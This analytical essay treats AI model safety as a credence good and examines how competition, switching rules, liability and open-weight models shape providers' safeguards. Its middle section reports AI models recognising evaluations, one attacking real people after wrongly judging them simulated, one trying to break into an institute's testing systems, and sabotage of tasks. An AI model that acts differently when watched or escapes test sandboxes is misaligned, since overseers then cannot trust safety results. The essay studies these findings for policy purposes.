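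### Quality that stays hidden after use

Buyers can inspect a chair before buying it and judge a restaurant after eating there, but they struggle to judge the quality of some goods even after using them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Car repairs are the usual example. The owner knows the car runs again, but not whether the part the mechanic replaced was really worn out.

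Customers can easily see some qualities of an AI model but not others. They know the price in advance, and a deployer soon notices if a chatbot keeps inventing refund rules. But a coding assistant can leave a security hole in a program that otherwise works perfectly, and the customer may not find out until after a break-in, or ever. Customers also can't normally check whether a provider deleted the data it promised to delete, or how well it protects its model's parameters from theft. And they can't check whether an agent that has behaved well for a year would still do so if it thought nobody could catch it.

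Even a buyer who knows what to look for may need an impractical amount of evidence. Suppose one assistant leaves a security hole in one out of 200 programs, and another in one out of 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer would need an expert to inspect about 9,400 programs from each. Few customers would finish these inspections before the provider replaced the model.

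Better information would help buyers avoid an assistant that writes insecure code. It would do less to protect other people, since buyers have little reason to act on harm to others. It could also help some buyers find the most permissive model.

### What a buyer can look up

The most detailed public information about a model is usually its system card, in which the provider describes the tests it ran before release. Each provider chooses its own tests, so the cards are better for comparing a model with its predecessors than with its rivals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one comparison with earlier models, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the models' internal activity for signs that a model recognised a test and that this affected its behaviour. It found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos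 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. This check requires access to a model's parameters, so OpenAI can't run it on Claude and Anthropic can't run it on GPT.

Providers can compare their models if they cooperate. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. On one set of factual questions, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the time when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A buyer could reasonably call either behaviour safer, depending on whether a wrong answer or a missing one would do more damage.

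Outside reviewers have often depended on the company they review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August report for the evaluation organisation METR. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. But a buyer who reads only published reviews can't know whether a company has blocked others.

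The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests on models from several providers. Its 2025 trends report covered more than 30 models but presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that testers could get past the safeguards of every system and that protection varied across companies. Buyers would most like to know about that variation, but they can't use aggregated results to choose a provider.

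Some of the institute's other work names models. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to share the problem. This helps a customer choose among Claude models but not between Anthropic and a rival. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, which is reassuring but doesn't help a buyer rank the four.

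Providers can also decline outside testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without giving it to the institute. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published direct comparisons of models from different countries. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. A difference that large matters to any buyer considering DeepSeek, but a comparison mainly between Chinese and American models gives little help to a customer choosing between OpenAI and Google. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American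 technology.

In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. The grades cover things that testing a model can't reveal, such as plans for controlling very powerful systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they rate the company as a whole, and much of the evidence comes from what companies publish or tell the graders. A company with excellent policies can still release a model that leaks files, and a buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would have found the same grade for both.

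A diligent buyer can therefore rule out some providers with especially weak safeguards. But most large customers are choosing between leading models, and it is much harder to tell which of those is safer.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model follows its intended goals. If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is.

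Such suspicion can also make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Suppose model A takes a forbidden action in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and model B in 2%. Neither takes the action when it suspects a test. If A suspects a test in 96% of test runs and B in 40%, A takes the action in 0.4% of test runs and B in 1.2%. A then looks three times safer than B, but it would take the action five times as often in real use if neither model suspected a test there.

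Evaluators could count only the runs in which a model shows no suspicion, but if it shows suspicion in 96% of runs, that would leave 40 out of 1,000. Forty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down, so some of those 40 runs may need to be excluded too.

The 96% figure counts cases in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. A model can consider this without believing it, and can believe it and still act as usual, so the figure doesn't show how often behaviour changed. Anthropic's 43% figure comes closer, because it counts transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

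A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behaviour worse. During a hacking test at UK AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. A bad test result therefore still matters when the model thought it was in a simulation, because the model could make the same mistake when a customer uses it.

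Cheating creates a similar problem for tests of what models can do, which providers use to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. UK AISI describes a hacking test, made impossible to solve by a configuration error, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. Evaluators who fail to catch such cheating may record a score that is a poor measure of the skill they meant to test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, so a badly misaligned model could have sabotaged its own tests.

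The trend is unfavourable for buyers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. If the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, published safety test results will be least reliable for the models that could do the most damage.

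### Whether the right model is answering

A buyer who has found a trustworthy test result still needs to know whether it applies to the model answering their requests. Many companies can host an open-weight model, and resellers offer access to closed ones. A host may serve a compressed copy that needs less memory, change the model's settings or substitute a cheaper model. These changes can be hard to detect because the customer sees only the text of the replies.

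Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. An auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a copy known to be genuine, and collects several replies from each. The test counts the places where two replies have the same character, then combines three averages:

D = (average match between two genuine replies) + (average match between two of the host's replies) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

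Suppose two genuine replies match in 30 places on average, two of the host's replies match in 34, and a genuine reply and a host's reply match in 25. Then D = 30 + 34 − 2 × 25 = 14. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, D would be close to zero. To check whether 14 could be due to chance, the auditor can mix all the replies, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often D is 14 or more.

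In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from the published models' replies, some by as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the replies. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, though the team shared no results with any company before publication.

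*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that different settings, as well as a different model, can change the replies, so a different pattern of replies doesn't prove fraud or poor quality. But safety tests of the original model may not apply to a modified copy, and the customer usually doesn't know about the change.

The method works less well against a host that is trying to hide something. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the original models' replies from those of compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model who made it doesn't help much either, because a host can instruct the model to give a false name. A host can also mix genuine and substitute replies, or recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This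 misleads the buyer in the same way as in the UK institute's work, where the model itself recognised the test.

Later audits of resellers found more serious problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often to people in countries where the providers don't sell. They checked 24 model offerings from three of these services, and 11 failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, responded like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score within two points of each other on difficult science questions, so a buyer who tried only those might not notice the difference. On competition mathematics, the genuine GPT-4o mini scored 14% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3%.

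The resellers' versions also scored differently from the official models on safety tests, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Under one jailbreak, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness (higher is more harmful), while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5 mini scored twice as high as the official model, although both scores were very low. A customer who looked only at the jailbreak scores would have thought the resellers' Gemini was safer, even though it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service.

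Many providers let customers pay for more reasoning before an answer, but a reseller can supply the right model and still quietly reduce its reasoning. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe reasoning effort as a credence good, because users can't see how much they got or tell whether it made a difference. Their check sends the same problem twice in random order, once with high effort and once with low. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the high-effort answer has less than a 1% chance of being better seven times in a row. Six of the seven resellers they audited failed on at least one model. Some reduced the effort, while others increased it on requests for little or none, which can add to the bill.

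These studies don't show that customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic get the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* left out well-documented services such as OpenRouter and Azure, and Gao and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where a genuine copy is available for comparison. But substitution weakens the discipline that switching is supposed to provide. A customer who gets bad answers from a fake GPT-5 may stop using GPT-5. OpenAI then loses business, while the reseller can still sell the same customer a fake Claude. A model's maker therefore has a reason to check its hosts. For example, *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks other companies' deployments of the Kimi models.

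### Garages that pass dirty cars

Economists have measured how competition affects hidden quality in several older industries. Vehicle emissions testing is the closest match for safeguards against misuse, because the customer wants leniency and other people breathe the pollution. New York State lets private garages test cars and limits what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, analyzed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

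The researchers could not assign competitors to garages at random, so other local differences may explain some of the pattern. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which supports the researchers' explanation that drivers leave strict garages when they have alternatives. They also found signs that new garages used leniency to break into the market, as a small AI provider might.

A garage could please the owner of a dirty car only by wrongly passing it and letting the pollution through. But most people who run into a model's safeguards have a legitimate request, so a more accurate filter would satisfy them. The study is therefore a better guide to customers who want dangerous help than to the much larger number who want fewer mistaken refusals.

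### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Investors rely on the ratings, but the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, grew quickly, and faster in some industries than in others.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries and years by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings were worse at predicting defaults. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Fitch's share raised the average rating by between a tenth and a half of a step, such as the step from A to A+.

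That effect is modest and may not be real. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the evidence in 2015 and argued that Fitch may have grown in industries that differed in other ways. Once they accounted for lasting differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

New competition has also made ratings stricter. When Standard & Poor's began rating American insurers, a field that A.M. Best had dominated, it applied a stricter standard than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that better-than-average insurers sought the new rating, presumably because it set them apart from weaker companies with the same grade from A.M. Best.

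The ratings evidence is most relevant to the organisations that evaluate AI models. A provider often decides which outside evaluators get early access and on what terms, much as a bond issuer chooses a rating agency. If evaluators compete for that access, the lenient ones may get more of it. But a provider confident in its model might prefer a strict evaluator, as the stronger insurers did, as long as customers know which evaluators are strict.

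### English hospitals under two sets of rules

Unlike drivers at an emissions test, patients want the quality that competition might improve. England's National Health Service tried competition between hospitals twice, with different rules about price. In the 1990s, health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care for their patients at negotiated prices. These buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

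In *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (2004), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Katherine Green studied deaths after heart attacks, adjusting for differences in patients and local areas. Hospitals that faced more competition had higher death rates, though the effect was small. In a 2008 study, Propper, Burgess and Denise Gossage found that competition had also shortened waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had neglected quality that buyers couldn't see in order to improve what buyers could see.

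From 2006, patients could choose between hospitals, and the government paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment, so a hospital could no longer attract patients by being cheaper. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared how death rates changed in places with many nearby hospitals and in places with few. Deaths after heart attacks fell more where patients had more choice, and spending did not rise. A market that was 10% less concentrated had a death rate about 3% lower.

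This is stronger evidence than the 1990s study because the researchers could follow the same hospitals before and after a change in the rules. But heart-attack patients are taken quickly by ambulance and rarely choose their hospital, so the result makes sense only if hospitals competing for planned operations also improved their emergency care. In 2021, Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani studied planned operations and found that hospitals with more rivals became worse at hip and knee replacements after the reform. They thought the likely reason was that the fixed price was less than those operations cost, so hospitals lost money on each extra patient.

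### When competition improves hidden quality

A formula that Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published in 1954 helps to reconcile these results. It describes how much a company that wants to maximise profit will spend on something that attracts customers. Applied to safety, it is

safety spending ÷ revenue = m × η

The margin m is the share of the price that is profit on one more sale. The response η is the percentage by which sales rise when safety spending rises by 1%. A company spends more on safety if customers respond strongly to it and each extra customer is profitable.

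When a company sets its own price, its most profitable margin is 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the percentage of sales it loses by raising the price by 1%. Easier switching makes customers respond more strongly to price, which cuts the margin. If customers can see how safe each model is, easier switching also makes them respond more strongly to safety. The table starts from a company with ε = 4 and η = 0.4, then doubles ε, and also doubles η where customers can see safety.

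| Situation | Margin (m) | Response to safety (η) | Safety spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before switching gets easier | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |
| Easier switching, free prices, visible safety | 12.5% | 0.8 | 10% |
| Easier switching, free prices, hidden safety | 12.5% | 0.4 | 5% |
| Easier switching, fixed price, visible safety | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |

The hospitals of the 1990s resemble the third row, since buyers could compare prices but not death rates. The hospitals after 2006 resemble the last row, except for hip and knee replacements, where the margin on an extra patient was apparently negative. For emissions tests, η was negative because customers avoided strict garages. The fixed price did not help there, because garages that could not compete on price could still compete on leniency.

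AI providers set their own prices and negotiate with large customers, so the market lacks the fixed prices that seem to have helped the hospitals. Flat monthly subscriptions come closer, but a provider has little financial reason to be careful in order to keep a subscriber who uses more computing than the fee covers, just as the hospitals had little financial reason to attract patients with bad hips.

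Buyers can see some harms more easily than others. A deployer can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, and news of a large leak of customers' files will probably reach other customers. These harms could fit the second row, where easier switching at least leaves the share of revenue spent on safety unchanged. Customers compare prices and benchmark scores, but they rarely learn about security holes in code, theft of a model's parameters, or behaviour that a model shows only when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, so these harms fit the third row better.

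For harm to others, η may be close to zero for most customers and negative for those whose work a safeguard interrupts. Better public tests could raise η if some customers care about strangers, as the people who left ChatGPT in March did, or expect to share the blame for the harm. But other customers could use the same tests to find the models that refuse least.

The formula treats safety as something a provider buys once for all its customers, such as pre-release tests or better detectors. Monitoring that uses extra computing for every request also raises the cost of each sale, so it is easier to cut when margins are thin. Providers may also care about safety for reasons unrelated to sales, and competition can't directly remove those reasons. Doctors and nurses in the 1990s presumably cared about their patients too, but death rates still seem to have been slightly higher where hospitals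 competed on price.

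## Can rules keep switching easy and safeguards in place?

If every provider must have the same safeguard, customers can't avoid it by switching. People who want easy switching and people who fear it could therefore both accept a common minimum set of safeguards, as long as someone can write and enforce one. Europe and the US government already have rules that make it easier to leave a provider, but these deal mainly with cost and dependence on a single provider.

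### Europe's rules on leaving a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates switching between cloud services. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a contract can require at most two months' notice before a switch begins. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running, give reasonable help and protect the data. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but must justify the delay. The customer can also extend the period once. After the period ends, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider must erase it.

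From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the switching process. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, data charges for using two providers in parallel, and their own migration costs. For AI models, migration is usually the largest of these costs. Text takes up little space, so transfer fees were probably never a big obstacle to leaving a model provider.

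The chapter may not cover AI models at all. It applies to services that give on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a model API sold to businesses by the token fits this definition because the customer is essentially buying computing. A consumer chat app probably doesn't fit, because its users pay for answers, much as streaming subscribers pay for music, and the European Commission's guidance places music streaming outside the definition. Götz (2026), in *SaaS, IaaS & AIaaS*, classes AI services as software services, which the chapter generally covers, but notes that lawyers disagree about heavily customised ones. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

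Even if the chapter covers model APIs, it leaves the most difficult barriers to switching in place. Gauci notes that the Act gives customers no way to obtain a model's parameters, so a fine-tuned model stays with the old provider. The Act also exempts trade secrets, and a provider could use that exemption to withhold encrypted reasoning records. Only sellers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, must help customers achieve equivalent results with the new provider, and nobody has to make sure that an old prompt works with a new model.

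A pending amendment would probably change little for AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, it would exempt custom-made services under contracts signed before September 12, 2025, as well as smaller providers, but would keep the ban on switching charges. Neither exemption would apply to basic infrastructure. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, calls the exemptions "rather narrow" in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), EU governments agreed their position on the wider package in October but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

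The chapter requires data security during a move but doesn't mention refusals, misuse monitoring or harm to outsiders. It could also separate the records used to monitor misuse. A recital (an explanatory note in the law), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, lets providers withhold security data if exporting them would expose the provider to cyberattacks. The tutoring company in the earlier example could therefore take its conversation logs but might have to leave behind the warnings about six student codes. The old provider would then have to erase the company's conversations, including those that led to the warnings, because the chapter has no explicit exception for evidence of misuse.

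### How the US government buys AI

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells American agencies to consider data portability and long-term interoperability so that they avoid costly dependence on a supplier. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the memorandum recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, clear prices, and the portability of data and models.

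According to the National Law Review, this memorandum also requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor an AI system's performance and risks, and to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency that changes models therefore has to check the new one, which the European rules don't require. But these checks concern the agency's own use of AI and don't require the provider to stop its other customers from misusing the same model.

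Purchasing rules can also push providers to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause did. A government that wanted to raise standards could instead refuse to buy from providers without adequate misuse monitoring. But a provider with few government customers could ignore the requirement.

### Who should have to meet a minimum standard

A law requiring certain safeguards would be most useful against harm to people other than the buyer, because buyers already have reasons to protect themselves. It could apply to providers, deployers or both, and the choice matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on deployers alone can make the finished product less safe.

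In their model, a provider makes a system safe up to some level p, and a deployer then raises it to a final level s. The simplest version assumes that the product earns revenue equal to s and that each company's costs grow with the square of its own improvement. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

provider: s/2 − p²

deployer: s/2 − (s − p)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than it would earn. The table compares this with three sets of legal minimums, using the same equal split.

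| Legal minimum | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product less safe, even though it was already safer than that. The provider knows that the deployer must now reach 0.49 with or without its help, so it does nothing, which loses it 0.005 in revenue but saves it 0.0625 in costs. The deployer does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself.

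Laufer and colleagues find that the 0.49 rule also lowers safety if the companies renegotiate the split after learning of it. They prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the deployer lowers safety. When both companies have to meet a suitable minimum, as in the last row of the table, safety doubles and both earn more. Each company wanted the other to do more, but neither could trust the other to do it without a law.

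Tsoy's model does not reproduce the backfiring. Tsoy attributes this to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not directly modeling competition or bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, but it is over how to divide revenue and takes place before anyone invests. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the provider has done its safety training, so a provider that does less safety training can charge less.

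The deployers also behave differently in the two models. Tsoy's deployers reach their own target whatever the provider does, even without a law. If that target is equivalent to 1,000 training examples, a legal minimum of 900 changes nothing, because the provider could already leave all the work to them. In the other model, an unregulated deployer adds the same 0.25 however little the provider does. The law forces the deployer to make up any shortfall, which gives the provider a reason to do less.

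Neither paper tests which description fits real companies. A travel agency would probably fix a chatbot that gave its customers bad legal advice, as Tsoy assumes. It has much less reason to add missing protections against misuse that harms strangers, so backfiring seems a greater danger there, at least where providers already do some of the safety work. A rule for deployers alone could also make models harder to swap, because a deployer that does the safety work by fine-tuning one provider's model has to repeat it whenever it changes provider.

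These are good reasons to regulate providers as well, but regulation can also fail. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, whereas a real regulator relies partly on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. Tsoy also finds that overly strict rules can drive a provider out of the market. Small providers are most at risk. A $20 million annual audit would cost a provider with $20 billion in sales 0.1% of its revenue, but it would cost one with $100 million in sales 20%.

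Fewer providers would mean fewer places to switch to. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that policymakers should generally make it easier for new AI companies to enter the market. It also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. A legal minimum for safeguards could add to this problem if every provider met it with the same filter, because one jailbreak might then work on all of them. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by specifying what a safeguard must achieve instead of how it works, and by applying the strictest requirements only to models with dangerous abilities.

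### Liability and published test results

Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, so the government doesn't have to decide in advance which safeguards they need. Liability can address harm to buyers and to others. But when switching is easy, courts have to make providers pay for more of the harm to get them to keep safeguards. In the example with the annoying safeguard, when switching was hard, the provider kept the safeguard if it expected to pay for more than 5% of the harm to strangers. When switching was easy, it had to expect to pay for more than 25%.

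Even a law that makes providers fully liable might not be enough. If only one victim in five can prove which model was involved, the provider expects to pay for 20% of the harm and still drops the safeguard. Proof gets harder when an offender uses several models, or when a gateway sends each request to a different one. Liability works better if deployers must record which model produced each answer. Even then, it would be a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost many times more than the provider could pay.

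Published test results mainly help buyers avoid harm to themselves. A law could require an independent body to run the same tests on every leading model and publish the results by name, which would give buyers much of the information they now lack. But small differences in the results could mislead them. If one model fails on 20 of 1,000 test prompts and another on 30, the second looks 50% worse, yet two equally safe models would differ by 10 or more failures about 15% of the time by chance.

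Regulators could publish full scores for faults that hurt the buyer, such as insecure code and leaked files, but only a pass or fail for resistance to misuse, to avoid pointing people to the most permissive model. They could also publish how often each model refuses legitimate requests, which would reward providers for making their filters more accurate.

### Warnings about dangerous users

Providers could tell one another about users they have banned, so that someone banned by one cannot simply move to another. This addresses harm to others and, unlike a minimum standard, works even if providers have different safeguards. But it would seriously intrude on privacy, because most of the people a detector flags may be innocent.

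Suppose 10,000 out of 100 million users are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. If providers shared the whole list and acted on it, a novelist or a security researcher could lose access to every major model at once, and easy switching would no longer protect people against one provider's mistake.

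Requiring a person to investigate before any warning goes out would remove many of these errors. Providers could also share descriptions of an offender's methods instead of the offender's name, as Anthropic did internally when it built detectors from the Kenyan operation's behaviour. That exposes less about individuals, although a description can also match an innocent person who works similarly. A law on sharing warnings would need time limits, a way to appeal, and rules on what providers may keep after a customer uses its right to have data erased.

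### Keeping protections in place during a swap

Keeping logs and test suites through a swap mainly prevents errors that hurt the deployer and its customers, though the logs may also help investigators trace misuse. The Data Act could help deployers keep their logs, because it lets a provider's customers take data with them, including inputs, outputs and the associated metadata. But this right helps only companies that use it, and an old test suite may miss new kinds of failure. Keeping conversations for longer also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

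A deployer can also replace its model in stages. Suppose an application handles 100,000 requests a day and the new model makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 requests. Switching every request overnight would cause about 350 serious mistakes in the first week. If the deployer sends only 1% of requests to the new model, it should expect three or four that week. The chance of at least one is 97%, so a deployer that checks those answers carefully will probably find the problem and can move all requests back to the old model.

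The European timetable leaves ample time for the six-week review described earlier. The notice period and the 30-day transition can together give a customer about three months, during which the old contract remains in force. But the transition rules do not stop a provider from retiring a model, and running two models costs more.

Staged replacement is also a poor response to a model that has become dangerous, since the deployer would keep sending that model most requests. Rules that require a trial period would therefore need an exception for emergencies. A deployer is better off in an emergency if it has already tested a replacement.

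### Why providers cannot simply agree on a minimum

A voluntary agreement among leading providers to keep safeguards in place would be quicker than legislation. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a safeguard that annoys customers affects them much like a price rise. Arguing that the agreement protects the public may not help. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, ruling that competitors cannot justify such a ban on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

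On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers cited the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. The case may fail because companies can hold similar views without agreeing to anything, but it could still make their lawyers more cautious about what executives discuss with rivals.

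Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because some kinds of cooperation carry much more legal risk than others. Companies can probably publish test methods or report a new jailbreak without much legal danger. They take a greater risk if they agree to delay releases, refuse the same customers or require the same safeguards. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

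Even if a waiver made an agreement legal, companies might not keep it. Each could still gain customers by quietly loosening its own safeguards, and customers might not notice any loss of safety. A binding law can penalize companies that do this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies ask for regulation partly because a law can hold all of them to a commitment they all prefer. But large providers may also want rules that burden smaller rivals, so regulators shouldn't assume that a minimum standard is well designed just because the largest companies support it.

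### Open-weight models remain available

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any minimum standard, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever other providers agree to. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, one such model, found that it would attempt hacking, which makes the problem serious, but that it was well behind the leading American models, which limits the problem.

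Open-weight models are closing that gap, with a lag of months. By December 3, the best open-weight model was a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it trailed the best public closed models by about three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from Epoch AI, found a longer lag in hacking, which is consistent with the government assessment.

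A minimum standard for closed models therefore mostly delays determined attackers. If a closed model learned to find a new kind of software flaw in January, an open-weight model might be able to do the same by July or August. Software companies could use those months to fix the flaws, perhaps with the closed model's help. The delay is less useful if companies are slow to install the fixes, or if the defence takes years to build, as it might against a new pathogen.

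A law could also require companies that host open-weight models to filter requests and monitor for misuse. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a host. Such a law would cover most casual users, but not a criminal group or government that runs the model on its own computers. It would also miss hosts in countries without one.

Regulators could instead require a safety test before a developer publishes a model's parameters, while the developer can still withhold them. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and a country that acted alone would mainly restrict its own developers. Swift reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories warned the US government in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Both groups have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells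 the chips that run open-weight models and the other three companies sell closed models. Restrictions would also take away a useful backup, such as the one Hugging Face turned to after its breach.

Swift thinks closed providers are already lowering their safeguards because keeping them strict no longer achieves much, citing the hacking filters on Anthropic's Opus 5, which intervene about 85% less often than those on its flagship. More accurate filters or a less capable model could also explain some of that difference. But the argument resembles the competitor clauses in providers' own rules, and a legal minimum would face the same pressure whenever a capable open-weight model appeared without comparable safeguards.

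Rules may reduce the commercial pressure to loosen safeguards more easily than the danger from determined attackers. Swift notes that on one large gateway, open-weight models account for 29% of use but less than 4% of revenue. If other markets are similar, closed providers compete for revenue mainly with one another, and a minimum safeguard standard that applied to all of them would remove much of their reason to loosen safeguards. The required safeguards would have to be accurate enough not to block much legitimate work, or more customers would move to models the standard doesn't cover.
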